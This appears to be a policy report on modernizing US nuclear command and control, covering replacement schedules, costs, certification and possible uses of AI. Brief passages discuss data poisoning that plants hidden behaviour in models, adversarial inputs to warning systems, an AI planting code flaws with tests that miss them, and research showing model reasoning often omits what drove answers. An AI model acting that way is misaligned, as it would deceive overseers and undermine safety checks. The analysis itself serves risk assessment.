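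Official dates for first use probably understate delays. In 2025 GAO reported that six large programmes had put back first use by more than a year. In 2026 it found only two, but eight others had delayed the tests, reviews or production decisions that have to come first, without changing their dates for first use. The E-130J has also delayed its production decision, and because its date of first use is secret, outsiders cannot check whether that date has moved too.

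Some delays come from outside the programme. The first Next-Gen OPIR satellite left the factory four months late, then lost more time to a crowded launch schedule. The launch delay still makes officers wait longer for the data they need, but it is weak evidence of whether the Pentagon can build such a satellite.

### What the replacement costs

The Congressional Budget Office estimated that sustaining and modernizing NC3 would cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034, an average of $15.4 billion a year. This total includes maintaining old equipment as well as buying new equipment, so it overstates the cost of replacement alone.

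The Congressional Research Service lists $1.3 billion in the fiscal year 2026 budget request for the new communications satellites, $1.8 billion for the E-4C and $1.2 billion for the submarine relay aircraft. Missile warning and tracking from space gets $3.5 billion in the ordinary budget, and the request assumed another $9.4 billion from a separate spending law of 2025. Three quarters of the $17.2 billion total is for satellites that detect and track missiles. One year's request is weak evidence of priorities over a decade, particularly when more than half of the money comes from a single law. Tracking satellites also serve missile defense, so the Congressional Budget Office may not count all of them as NC3. But the priorities match the schedule, in which new sensors arrive before most of the new command aircraft.

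The estimate is more likely to be too low than too high if NC3 follows the pattern of other Pentagon purchases. GAO's June 2025 assessment found that the combined cost estimates for 30 large programmes had risen by $49.3 billion in a year. Its 2026 assessment found a further rise of $51.8 billion among programmes also covered in the 2025 assessment. Sentinel and a few very expensive ships strongly affect these totals, so the rise for a typical radio or satellite programme may be smaller.

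### What changes between replacements

The tables count only replacements of whole systems, but much of NC3 changes in other ways. The United States upgrades its early-warning radars from time to time without replacing them, as it does Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment, the network that combines the sensor data. Neither has distinct generations to list in a table, yet together they cover most of the path from a sensor's first detection to the officers who call a conference.

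Aircraft also receive new equipment during their service lives, so an aircraft's delivery date does not show how old its radios are. The E-6 had been in service for nine years when the Navy converted it from the A version to the B version. The B-52, a type more than 70 years old, will carry a receiver that went into production for it in 2024. Boeing now plans to deliver the next two presidential aircraft in mid-2028 and mid-2029, almost three years late, and the Air Force intends to upgrade their communications after that, on a schedule it has not settled.

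The Space Force spent more than 13 years and $7 billion on a new control system for the GPS satellites before terminating it in April 2026. It will improve the existing system instead, after a study found that less risky. GPS is mainly a navigation service, so the case is relevant to NC3 only by comparison, but FORGE is also a large software project for controlling satellites. The GPS case shows that replacing software can be as slow as replacing aircraft. The military also decided in this case that improving the old system would meet its needs.

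New equipment is easier to upgrade if it has a modular open design, with standard connections that let engineers replace one part without rebuilding its neighbours. Neither of the Next-Gen OPIR satellite programmes has adopted such a design, according to GAO. The E-130J programme has a written plan for one but has not begun implementing it, while Sentinel has started implementing its own. Operators can send new software to a satellite in orbit but cannot fit a new processor, so a Next-Gen OPIR satellite will have to work with the computers it was launched with. Operators can replace the computers in the ground system that handles its data.

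A single figure for the length of "the NC3 cycle" therefore makes the warning network look harder to change than it is, and the command aircraft easier to replace than they have been.

### When this round arrives

An interval of 50 years does not mean a wait of 50 years, because an old system's successor may already be in the factory.

Under plans current in October 2026, the B-52's low-frequency receivers will enter use by mid-2027. The polar warning satellites should follow in 2030, and the Air Force expects to finish delivering the successor to SACCS that same year. Sentinel is due in the early 2030s. The first bomber terminals for AEHF are due in about 2033 and the last by late 2037. The E-6B must leave service by late 2038 unless the Navy extends its life again. The main dates missing from this sequence are those for the E-4C and the new communications satellites.

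Further delays are likely, but only very large ones would turn this into a wait of several decades. If the aircraft replacing the E-6B ran ten years late, as the successor to SACCS has, they would arrive in 2048, 22 years from now. That would be an extreme case among the systems listed here, and the warning satellites would be in use long before then.

Because replacements are so far apart, anything the designers leave out of this round could be missing for decades. A command aircraft that enters service in 2035 and lasts as long as the E-4B has would still be flying in the 2080s. Upgrades could change its computers, as they have on older aircraft, but its electrical power, cooling and equipment space would be harder to alter. The Navy settled detailed requirements for the E-130J before development began, and its officials say they cannot deliver less than those requirements. GAO thinks the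 programme is still early enough in development to be restructured around a design that the Navy can improve in steps.

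## Why replacement is slow and why AI is hard to certify

New NC3 equipment is slow to arrive because it has to survive a nuclear attack, pass special safety reviews and replace a system that has to keep running. Several organizations share the work, and most of them have bigger programmes to pay for. AI is hard to certify for different reasons, mainly that nobody can read a trained model line by line or test it on a real attack. Those problems will remain once the new equipment is in service, so its delivery date is not a reliable way to predict when AI could follow.

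### What holds up new equipment

Much NC3 equipment must be hardened, meaning built to keep working through the effects of nuclear explosions. A warhead that explodes above the atmosphere releases gamma rays, which knock electrons loose from the air below. The moving electrons produce an electromagnetic pulse that drives damaging currents through antennas, cables and power lines. In July 1962 an American test 400 kilometres above the Pacific put out streetlights in Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometres away, and the radiation it left in orbit disabled several satellites. Engineers protect equipment with metal shielding, filters on incoming cables and chips that tolerate radiation. The market for such chips is small, and they usually lag commercial ones by several generations. A new part can undo the protection, for instance if its cable leaves a gap in the shielding, so engineers must retest the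 assembled system. Large AI models need recent processors, so hardening limits their use most in satellites and aircraft, and least in office computers that planners don't expect to survive an attack.

Certification adds more time. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Certification Program* (2020), units may use only certified items in nuclear operations. The program office must first obtain design certification, which covers compatibility with the weapon, safety of the design, operating rules and technical manuals. Separate offices approve each of these, and the operating rules go up to an under secretary of defense. Operational certification then requires trained and vetted crews and a successful inspection. A late submission to one office can therefore delay all the later steps.

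NC3 also has to keep working while engineers replace it. Davis (2026), in *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces*, described the mission of the Air Force's bomber and missile command as "to sustain our current forces while simultaneously fielding the next generation". For a command system, this usually means running old and new equipment together, comparing their outputs and moving users across in groups. Meanwhile, the service pays for two sets of spares, training and staff. Equipment of different ages can also produce different results. In the 1980s, GAO found that computers at NORAD, the American-Canadian command that assesses warnings of an attack on North America, processed and displayed data differently from those at the three other main command posts. This could have briefly confused officers in different places about the size of an attack.

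Split ownership adds delay because a new service often depends on several programmes and can't start until the last one is finished. If it depended on five programmes, each with an 80 percent chance of finishing on time, the chance that all five would do so is only about a third, assuming their delays were unrelated. Hays notes that Strategic Command now leads the NC3 enterprise, but he thinks other organizations still have too many of the responsibilities. Coordination has been difficult even within one branch of the military. In 2017, GAO found that the Air Force understood the short-term needs of its 62 NC3 component systems but lacked the resources to work on long-term ones, according to *GAO: Air Force Needs to Focus Sustainment of Nuclear Command* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. Four of the six programmes GAO reviewed had compressed schedules, so any development problem could delay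 them.

When so many parts have to fit together, officials tend to fix the requirements early. Contractors need a settled specification to design to, and safety offices need one to certify against, but that specification is years old by the time the equipment arrives. Senators Hart and Goldwater found in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) that a typical upgrade to warning systems took five to seven years from concept to use. In most cases the computers were functionally obsolete before anyone used them. Officials can change the requirements along the way, but that means redesign and further delay.

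Finally, NC3 competes for money with missiles, submarines and bombers. Gebara (2026) told Congress that the Air Force is replacing everything "from delivery platforms to the command, control, and communications architecture". The Congressional Budget Office estimated that all US nuclear forces would cost $946 billion from 2025 through 2034, of which NC3 accounts for $154 billion, or about 16 percent. In 2024 the Pentagon raised its estimate for the Sentinel missile by about $63 billion, which is two fifths of the ten-year NC3 figure, although it will spend that money over more years. The direct evidence that NC3 loses out is older and comes from Hart and Goldwater. They concluded that missile warning fell in priority when the Air Force cut its bomber defenses, because one command was responsible for both, even though the warning mission was growing. It is harder to name an NC3 programme that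 Sentinel's overruns have delayed.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

NORAD's attempt to replace its warning computers ran into most of these problems and gave operators of such systems good reason to distrust changes. The programme, 427M, began in 1968 and grew to 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) traced its delays to divided management and unsuitable equipment. Eight contractors worked under four Air Force contract offices, only one of which was at NORAD.

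In 1970 the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff told NORAD to use the standard computers and software that other military command posts were getting. The software was not made for data that needs an immediate response, and the computers were too small. NORAD had to postpone 49 missile warning requirements. It also spent nearly $3 million a year, almost a quarter of its software resources, on making the software respond quickly enough.

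GAO compared 427M with NORAD's calculation of how long a typical computer upgrade took. The last figure for 427M assumes first use in November 1981, as then planned.

| Stage | Typical upgrade, months | 427M, months |
|---|---|---|
| Approval, specification and purchase | 34 | 34 |
| Site preparation and delivery | 12 | 26 |
| Software conversion | 12 | 69 |
| Testing | 6 | 26 |
| Total | 64 | 155 |

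The Air Force accepted the system in September 1979 although it was deficient, according to another GAO review. On 9 November, somebody accidentally fed simulated attack data into the live warning computers, which then showed a mass raid. Most accounts say the data came from a training tape, while GAO refers to test scenario data. The mistake was possible because NORAD tested software on the same system it used to detect missiles. It later built a separate test facility for $16 million.

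The next false alarm came at 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980. According to Hart and Goldwater, a display at Strategic Air Command, which then controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles launched from submarines and, 18 seconds later, more. Bomber crews started their engines, and a command aircraft in the Pacific took off. Within minutes, officers concluded that the data were false because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no plausible pattern, and displays at different command posts showed different attacks.

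One faulty chip in the equipment that assembled NORAD's outgoing messages caused the false warning. NORAD constantly sent messages to check its lines, and these had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip changed some of the zeros to 2s at random. NORAD had no display of what it was sending, so its own officers saw nothing wrong. On 6 June they ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The error came back, the other command posts received another false warning, and bomber crews started their engines again.

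Two of the three alarms therefore happened because people were testing or investigating a live system, so an operator could reasonably conclude that any change is dangerous. Leaving a system alone is not safe either, since the 3 June alarm came from a part that failed. The remedies were also changes to the system. NORAD gave the line checks a different format, added software to compare each outgoing message with the data behind it, and installed a display of what it was sending.

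The investigators were able to find out what had happened, but it took a lot of work for a single component with a known job. Air Force specialists checked more than 3,000 wires, and four organizations examined tarnish on the chip's pins and ruled it out as the cause.

People at the time disagreed about why the computers had been so late. Hart and Goldwater blamed the purchasing rules, under which the military bought missile warning computers the same way it bought payroll computers. They pointed out that once officials treated the separate test facility as urgent, they approved it in less than two months instead of the usual 12 to 18. GAO found no evidence that the rules had caused the delays or the false alarms. The figures support GAO on the delays, since approval and purchase took the normal 34 months and most of the extra time went into software and testing.

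The next replacement did not go well either. In 1981, NORAD planned to have new warning computers in 1988. By 1985, GAO reported that false events were still occurring and that modern computers would not be ready until 1992 at the earliest. In 1991, GAO found that the Air Force had put off some requirements until the end of the program to stay within its near-term cost and schedule goals. The finished system would cost at least $360 million more than the Air Force had told Congress.

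### What trained models add

Certifiers trust ordinary nuclear software largely because they understand how it works. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), verifiers evaluate the source code, which should be intelligible and easy to audit even if another program generated it. In the strictest review, a separate organization looks for sabotage as well as mistakes. The software must not be able to modify its own instructions, and units may field only the exact version that passed.

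The audit requirement would be hard for a trained model to meet, because reviewers may be able to read the code that runs it but not the numbers that determine its behaviour. The ban on self-modification is easier to satisfy because engineers can freeze a model before fielding it, though this would probably rule out models that keep learning in service. These requirements do not amount to a ban on AI, since a program office can ask for a deviation from any of them. But they fit security planners' historical preference for systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable, which Mishra and Reiner (2025) describe in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*.

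These criteria apply mainly to software that handles the data for targeting, arming, launching or releasing a weapon, so they do not cover all of NC3. A device that relays an encrypted order but cannot read or alter it does not count as affecting safety. Aircraft mission-planning software does not need this certification either, on the grounds that a person enters the targeting data into the weapon system. Certification is therefore a strong barrier to AI close to the weapons but may be a much weaker one in planning, where a model could shape the options that people consider.

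Certifiers have to rely on testing for the parts of an AI system they cannot read, and the record of missile warnings gives them little to test on. According to Hart and Goldwater, officers held 147 conferences from January 1979 through June 1980, or about 98 a year, to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America. None turned out to be an attack, so a model trained on such a record would have only false alarms to learn from.

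Even the rate of false alarms would take a long time to establish. To be 95 percent confident that a model would mistake fewer than one in 1,000 of these events for an attack, NORAD would need to test it on about 3 ÷ 0.001, or 3,000, independent events without a single mistake. At 98 events a year, that would take just over 30 years. Engineers could save time by replaying recorded events if the sensors that recorded them were similar enough to the current ones. They would have to estimate the rate of missed attacks from simulations, and the estimate could be no better than their guesses about how an enemy would attack.

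Ordinary engineering has a way around such numbers. The Pentagon has long required the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation in normal storage and handling to be below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. Engineers can show this without testing three billion weapons. They establish that several independent barriers would all have to fail, and they understand each barrier well enough to estimate how likely that is. They cannot yet break a large trained model into parts they can analyze this way.

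A model's test results can also go out of date. A frozen model can always give the same answer to the same input, but a small change in the input may produce a very different answer. Mishra and Reiner note that AI built for a narrow task often needs retraining when its environment changes. New sensors would be such a change, so a model trained on data from today's warning satellites would need new tests, and perhaps new training, before it could use data from their successors. Modernization could therefore invalidate a model's certification.

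A language model can write out reasons for its answer, but this does not solve the problem, because the reasons may leave out what actually caused the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the answer into questions and looked at cases where a model had evidently used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better. Still, an officer cannot assume that a sensible explanation describes how the model reached its warning, so it is weaker evidence than the investigators of 1980 could get by taking out the chip and testing it.

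Testing is harder still because an enemy would look for an input that fools the model, however rare. A very low error rate on randomly chosen tests is little evidence that no such input exists. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* warns that attackers could plant hidden behaviour by corrupting the training data, or later feed a model inputs designed to distort early-warning analysis. The Air Force criteria address a similar danger in the programs that turn source code into machine code. Developers must obtain these programs in a way that hides their nuclear purpose, for example by buying them anonymously. Anonymous buying would protect less against corrupted training data if the model had learned from the open internet, where anyone can post.

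Dual phenomenology offers some protection, since an enemy would have to fool both satellites and radars. It would offer less if one AI model combined the data from both and officers saw only its output. Officers recognized the false alarm of June 1980 partly because they could compare NORAD's messages with data directly from the sensors.

Rapid AI development is more likely to keep the newest models out of NC3 than to keep AI out altogether. AI companies replace their leading models every few months, while certification applies to one exact version, so a certified model would soon lag behind the newest ones. The military accepts this lag in other software, and it could keep using an older model that did its job well, as long as engineers could still correct any weaknesses found later.

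### Proposed standards for testing AI

The Federation of American Scientists memo comes closest to proposing a test standard. It recommends that the Pentagon's nuclear policy offices, Strategic Command, the research agency DARPA and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads, write a common framework for assessing AI risks. Evaluators would test a model on data like those it would handle in service, which may be secret, and measure how often it confidently presents false information. They would observe operators using it while tired, distracted or under pressure, to see whether the operators rely on it too much. They would also simulate attacks on both the model and its users.

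Hays similarly recommends independent audits, attacks by friendly testers and continuous checking after deployment. He also wants AI systems to follow transparent, easily understood steps, but acknowledges that this gets harder as the systems become more capable.

These proposals are sensible, and the tests on tired operators address a weakness that an audit of source code would miss. But neither sets a pass mark. An evaluator could complete every test in the memo and still not know whether one false warning in 1,000 is acceptable, or how many simulated attacks a model must detect to be trusted. Under the existing criteria for nuclear software, verifiers are expected to explain how their test data represent real scenarios, which would be the hardest part of the report to write for a model meant to recognize a large attack.

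### Ways to shorten the cycle

People who expect faster modernization can point to changes in Pentagon purchasing, software architecture and AI itself. Their effects differ, as the table shows. None of these remedies has yet been used on a large NC3 programme from start to finish, so the entries are judgements based on how each one works.

| Obstacle | Acquisition reform | Modular software | AI for old code and test evidence |
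|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening | Little effect | Lets software change without new hardware | Little effect |
| Certification | Little effect | Less retesting after small changes | Faster paperwork, same approvals |
| Running old and new together | Little effect | Lets engineers replace one function at a time | Helps engineers work out what old code does |
| Split ownership | Helps within a service | Helps if all owners use the same connections | Little effect |
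| Early requirements | Helps | Helps | Little effect |
| Competition for money | Some freedom to move funds | Little effect | Lower software costs, possibly |
| Testing a trained model | Little effect | Can limit the harm a bad model does | May produce more simulations, but no real attacks |

The acquisition reforms are extensive. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the software pathway, which favours frequent small releases, the preferred route for software programmes. That August the Pentagon began to dismantle the joint process in which senior officers reviewed each service's requirements. In November Hegseth announced that new portfolio executives would each run a group of related programmes, with more freedom to move money among them and to relax requirements to save time. The Space Force recently moved FORGE, the ground system for the warning satellites, to the software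 pathway, an early use of this approach in NC3.

NORAD's experience suggests that speeding up purchasing alone would leave most of the delay in place. If the Air Force had approved and bought the 427M computers instantly, the programme would still have taken 121 months, because so much of the delay came later. The current reforms go further, and a portfolio executive with authority over the whole programme might have refused the unsuitable computers or replaced the four contract offices with one. But NC3 belongs to several services, and a portfolio executive in the Air Force does not control the Navy's aircraft. The reforms also do not change the physics of hardening or give the safety offices more staff.

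GAO cited a 1982 Air Force study which found that NORAD's software at Cheyenne Mountain was difficult to modify because missile warning, air defense and other functions were integrated in it. Modular software addresses this problem. The Air Force's safety criteria already give separate modules some advantage, because a change that does not touch nuclear code may need only regression testing, which checks that existing functions still work and does not require an independent verifier. In 2022 the Air Force also added rules for continuous delivery, which means releasing software in frequent small updates. However, its safety office certifies each software release as a whole, and under the criteria programmes should not expect separate approval for components.

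Engineers could also put an AI model in a module that cannot send commands to weapons or change the sensor data that officers see. Certifiers would then have to trust the barrier more than the model. The barrier would protect against accidents inside the software, but the model's output could still mislead the people who read it.

AI could speed up rewriting old code, which took 69 of the 155 months NORAD spent on 427M. In 2024 DARPA began a programme called TRACTOR to automatically translate code from C, a language from the 1970s, into Rust, which prevents many common memory errors. Assembly language, which SACCS uses, is harder to translate because the code contains less information about what its authors intended. If AI had cut NORAD's software conversion to the typical 12 months, 427M would have taken 98 months. This would have saved more time than instant purchasing. The estimate is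 optimistic, because part of the work was forcing unsuitable computers to do the job. Even so, the argument from slow replacement depends on the assumption that progress in AI won't affect the pace of modernization, which may be wrong.

AI could also draft test cases, trace each requirement to the code that meets it and prepare the reports that certifiers need. But under the strictest Air Force review, the verifying organization must be separate from the developers in management, funding and technical work, and it must write its own tests for sabotage without relying on theirs. If developers and verifiers used the same AI model, both could miss the same flaws, and an attacker who had corrupted the model could use it to plant a flaw in the code and write tests that miss it. Using different models would reduce that risk, though models trained on much the same public code may still make some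 of the same mistakes. People would still have to check the evidence and sign the certificate, so AI would save more time in preparing a system for review than in the review itself.

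## Where AI can enter before the equipment is replaced

Much NC3 work could use AI with the equipment in service today. The second premise of the argument from slow replacement is that AI cannot enter NC3 until governments replace the equipment. This is close to true for message routing and for the crews who carry out orders. It is false for maintenance, intelligence analysis, war planning and advice to leaders, because a person can read a model's output on a separate computer and act on it. It is partly true for warning data and attack assessment, where engineers would have to add software or copy the data to another machine but would not need new satellites or radars. According to the public record, the United States has made little use of AI in these ways so far, and mostly in maintenance, research and conventional operations.

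Where AI can enter NC3 depends partly on what counts as entering, since NC3 includes people and procedures as well as equipment. If a planner asks a language model to compare two strike options and copies the answer into a briefing, the model has influenced a nuclear plan without any change to NC3 equipment. A defender of the second premise could reply that AI enters NC3 only when it runs on NC3 equipment. That definition makes the second premise easier to defend, but it weakens the third, that AI changes nuclear risk mainly by entering NC3, because the planner's model would then have influenced a nuclear plan from outside NC3.

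### Seventy years of automated warning

American warning officers have worked from computer summaries since the 1950s. In the SAGE air-defence network, the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System and the Defense Support Program satellites, the automation came with new equipment that engineers had designed around it, which fits the second premise. Later automation was sometimes added to existing machines. After the false alarm of June 1980, NORAD added software that compared each outgoing warning with the data behind it, years before getting new warning computers. Air Force programmers have also kept revising SACCS, the message network that used floppy disks until 2019.

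The early systems also made unforeseen mistakes. On 5 October 1960, the first missile warning radar, newly in service in Greenland, picked up echoes from the rising moon, and the system reported a large missile attack. Officers doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. Engineers could find the cause and write a rule to exclude the moon. A similar mistake in a trained model would be harder to trace, although machines were already interpreting sensor data for officers in 1960.

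### What each function would need

The cyber policy researcher Herbert Lin (2025) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that machine learning is another way of programming a computer, so AI is potentially usable wherever nuclear forces use computers. This would refute the second premise, but it is too broad for the oldest machines, since the 1970s computers in SACCS could not hold even a small model. People can often get around an old machine, though, by running the model on a new one and reading the result.

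Hays sorts such uses by risk. He calls a use high-risk if failure could have catastrophic or irreversible strategic consequences. Medium-risk uses could impair decisions, cause more errors or create instability, and low-risk uses mainly support other work. He rates particular uses rather than whole functions, and calls the ratings illustrative. The table gives his rating for the closest use. It also lists the minimum equipment that AI would need, which is inferred from how the systems work.

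| Function | Possible use of AI | Minimum equipment | Hays's rating of the closest use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Predict which part will fail | Separate computer | Low |
| Intelligence analysis | Search images, rank reports | Separate computer | Medium |
| Processing of warning data | Tell missiles from debris and glare | New software on existing ground computers, or a separate computer with a copy of the data | No direct rating |
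| Attack assessment | Estimate whether an attack is under way | As for warning data | High, if an opaque model drives the decision |
| War planning | Propose targets, routes and options | Separate computer | Medium |
| Advice to leaders | Forecast an enemy's reaction | Separate computer | High, if leaders in a hurry treat it as authoritative |
| Message routing | Send orders around a jammed link | New hardware on most old links | Medium |
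| Execution by crews | Check an order and launch | New hardware | High, without human authorization |

Old equipment delays some uses of AI, but not necessarily the most dangerous ones. AI could advise leaders in a fast-moving crisis, a high-risk use, with only a laptop in the room where they meet. Rerouting messages is a medium-risk use and would mostly have to wait for new equipment.

Maintenance is the easiest use of AI to introduce before the equipment is replaced. A model trained on past failures and sensor readings predicts which part is likely to fail next, and technicians replace that part before it fails. The model does not have to run on the equipment it monitors, which may be very old. Lin points to an AI-enabled maintenance program that the Air Force chose as its standard system in 2023. Hays suggests similar tools for antennas and hardened communications equipment.

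Intelligence analysts also work outside the warning network, with images, intercepted signals and reports, but officers use their conclusions to judge whether an alarm is plausible. A report that an adversary's missile submarines are all in port, for instance, makes a warning of submarine launches harder to believe. A model that set the order in which analysts read reports could therefore influence the officers' judgement without being connected to a warning computer.

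A model that processed warning data on a satellite would probably have to wait for the next satellite, because operators cannot fit a new processor in orbit. On the ground, U.S. Space Command runs the Missile Warning Center and the system that combines the sensor data, while Strategic Command remains responsible for the integrity of the whole warning network. This division appears in *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, which the Senate Armed Services Committee put to Correll in 2025 before he became head of Strategic Command. Engineers could add a model to the existing ground software, but that would reopen certification of a program that officers already rely on. They could instead run the model beside that software on a copy of the data, which would leave the program unchanged but give officers two answers to reconcile.

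AI could also enter through a new source of data. Correll told the committee that he wanted to improve the existing warning network cheaply by connecting "non-traditional" sensors to it. His answer did not mention AI, but if the software in such a sensor used a trained model to decide what to report, the model's output would reach the warning network without anyone installing AI there. General Cotton, Correll's predecessor, called in 2024 for research into "indirect integration of AI into nuclear decision-making processes", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*. The phrase fits this case, though he may have meant something else.

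Attack assessment could use the same computers as warning data, but it requires a different kind of judgement. Lin argues that an AI that combined all the sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken the training tape of November 1979 for a real attack. A realistic tape contains everything that the sensors would report in an attack, so only somebody who looked beyond the data could tell that it was false. That is true of an AI that received its data from NORAD's computers, where the tape was running, but an AI with its own lines to the satellites and radars would have had a good chance of spotting the error, because the sensors had detected no attack. Lin's example is therefore a strong argument against placing a model after the point where errors can enter the data, but a weaker one against using AI for assessment at all.

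Most war planning takes place in peacetime, when planners can use AI now and have time to check what it proposes. One of Lin's examples is finding the best flight path for a cruise missile. Hays also sees a use for AI after a first strike, when planners would need to know quickly which forces and communications links had survived. That would be much harder with a separate computer, since the model would need live reports over damaged links and the computer might not survive. AI planning during a war may therefore have to wait for hardened equipment.

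For advice to leaders, Hays imagines something like a war game that runs during a crisis, simulating an adversary's reactions and identifying options that advisers had missed. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, wants the Pentagon to use language models in this way to understand how a conflict might escalate. He opposes reducing human involvement in launch decisions because he thinks the risks would probably outweigh the benefits. No technical barrier would ensure that models were used for advice without reducing human involvement. An adviser could consult a model before joining the president's conference call, without any change to the equipment that carries the call.

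Message routing fits the second premise better. An AI that moved orders from a jammed satellite link to a working one would need control over radios and switches, many of which cannot accept its commands. Hays warns that automatic rerouting could accidentally exclude some of the people who should take part in a decision. Monitoring a network requires much less, because a model can look for signs of a cyberattack in a copy of the traffic and alert a technician, who decides what to do. This can work on an old network if the network produces digital records.

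Launch crews would have the least use for AI. They compare an order with sealed codes, which either match or don't. To put a model in control, engineers would have to replace the switches and locks that now require two people, and rules against automated launch would also be an obstacle. Hays notes that the designers of the electronic locks on the weapons wanted to slow the process to leave time for a last human check, so speeding it up would not clearly help. Lin knows of no serious proposal to let a computer decide on a launch.

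### Plans, research and operational use

Strategic Command has spoken in favour of AI for at least two years. In 2024 Cotton said that AI would improve the command's decisions but "must never" make them. He suggested using it to automate data collection and speed up data sharing with allies. In his March 2025 statement to the Senate, he said that the command needed data scientists and advanced computing platforms at several levels of classification to make full use of AI, which suggests that it was not yet doing so. The Pentagon can provide these staff and office computers without waiting for a new satellite or command aircraft.

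The next step was a research programme, the NC3 Innovation Alliance. U.S. Strategic Command's NC3 Enterprise Center invited companies, universities and other organizations to join it on 4 March 2026, in *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA) Opportunity* (2026). Members must be based in the United States and free of foreign control. The first of its research topics is the use of AI, quantum and other new technologies in "C3 scenarios", and the others include cybersecurity and protection against electromagnetic pulse. In July, Nebraska Defense Research Corporation announced in *a new collaboration for innovation* (2026) that it had joined.

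The alliance is still far from putting an AI system into service. Under this kind of agreement, the government may share staff, facilities and data with its partners, but it cannot legally pay them. The center can buy little on its own, and when the Senate committee asked whether the center should have a limited power to acquire systems, Correll said no. The Air Force, the Navy or another organization would therefore have to adopt a successful experiment, find money for it and take it through certification.

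The most concrete published plan is for an AI agent that could search the Minuteman III missile's records. The Air Force asked companies about such an agent in a notice on 24 July 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force seeks AI tool to help manage Minuteman III ICBM sustainment* (2026). The records are spread over about 60 unconnected systems, including local hard drives, so staff spend many hours on jobs such as working out when a part needs replacing. The agent would bring design drawings, maintenance data and other records into a single interface in near real time. It would start with sensitive but unclassified data and might later handle secret data. The notice mentions no role for AI in launching missiles.

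In this case, slow replacement is a reason to adopt AI. The Air Force has to keep 400 Minuteman missiles ready for longer than it planned because their replacement, Sentinel, is years late. As the missiles age, their records create more work and an AI search tool becomes more useful. Such a tool would not involve the missiles' command links, but the same incentive applies to any old part of NC3 with badly organized records.

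It is still only a request for information, and the Air Force says that earlier attempts to bring the data together failed. An agent that can read all 60 systems would also give a spy a single target. In July the Air Force awarded $31 million to Air, a company formerly called Govini, to map the supply chains for its land-based missiles. How that work would fit with the new agent is unclear.

Other work is experimental, including the missile-tracking algorithms and the tests of language models at the weapons laboratories. Hays reports that the Space Force is also exploring AI to help tell real missiles from space debris and reflected sunlight. The Pentagon is developing Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, an effort to link sensors, commanders and weapons across all the services, using AI to combine the data and identify threats. The effort is meant for conventional operations, but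 most NC3 systems also serve conventional forces, so its tools could reach shared equipment before anyone decides separately whether to use them for nuclear operations.

The clearest operational use is in military intelligence. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that Project Maven has applied AI to surveillance data since 2017, and that the Pentagon used AI this year for intelligence analysis and planning in its operations in Iran. These uses are conventional, but they show that commanders will rely on AI in planning a war. Lin cites a 2023 Pentagon announcement that it would deploy an AI-enabled system to watch the airspace around Washington, a use closer to early warning. Within NC3, the only current work that Scharre and Depp name is in cybersecurity, and they do not say whether the tools are in daily use.

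Secrecy prevents a firmer account. Lin wrote in 2025 that it was not publicly known how any country used AI for any specific purpose in nuclear command. The uses that become public are probably not a representative sample. The Air Force can advertise for a maintenance tool because the first data are unclassified, but it is unlikely to advertise for a model that proposes targets. The lack of public examples is therefore weak evidence that AI is not used in war planning. It is better evidence that AI is not used in message routing, because new radios and terminals usually appear in budgets.

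### How three assessments of the risk differ

Hays wants the United States to use AI in modernizing NC3, within strict limits. His ratings usefully separate support jobs from dangerous ones, but the division is less clear than his three columns suggest. He considers routine monitoring of the warning sensors low-risk. But if a model wrongly reported that a radar was faulty, officers might dismiss a real warning from that radar, or lose the second source they need to reject a false warning from another sensor. The risk of a monitoring tool depends on how people use its output, which can change after the tool has passed its tests.

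Lin starts from the features of a use rather than from the function it serves. In his view, AI carries less risk under these conditions:

- little is at stake if it fails;
- private companies want the same kind of tool;
- people have time to review the output;
- evaluators have clear criteria for judging it;
- operators can isolate it when it fails;
- there is some way to limit the damage.

The Minuteman search tool meets most of these conditions. Many companies want software that searches scattered records, technicians can check the result against the original drawing, and the Air Force could return to its present methods if the tool failed. A model that advises a president during an attack would meet almost none of them. Nobody would have much time to review the advice, and evaluators could not easily determine the correct answer, even afterwards.

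Lin also argues that the risks and benefits of AI in nuclear command depend on a country's nuclear posture, meaning its forces, command arrangements, doctrine and priorities. This limits how far ratings like Hays's apply outside the United States. A model that assesses attacks would be more dangerous in a country that fears losing its missiles on the ground, and so expects to launch on warning, than in one that trusts its submarines to survive. Hays wants the United States to lead talks on international limits to AI in nuclear systems, but Lin thinks such agreements are unlikely because even very intrusive inspections could hardly verify them. He puts more trust in limits that countries set for themselves.

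Paul Scharre and Michael Depp argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (War on the Rocks, 2024) that AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning and making retaliatory forces more resilient, but could have "world-ending effects" if governments used it badly. Looking back in June 2026, they wrote that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which cared more about planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work.

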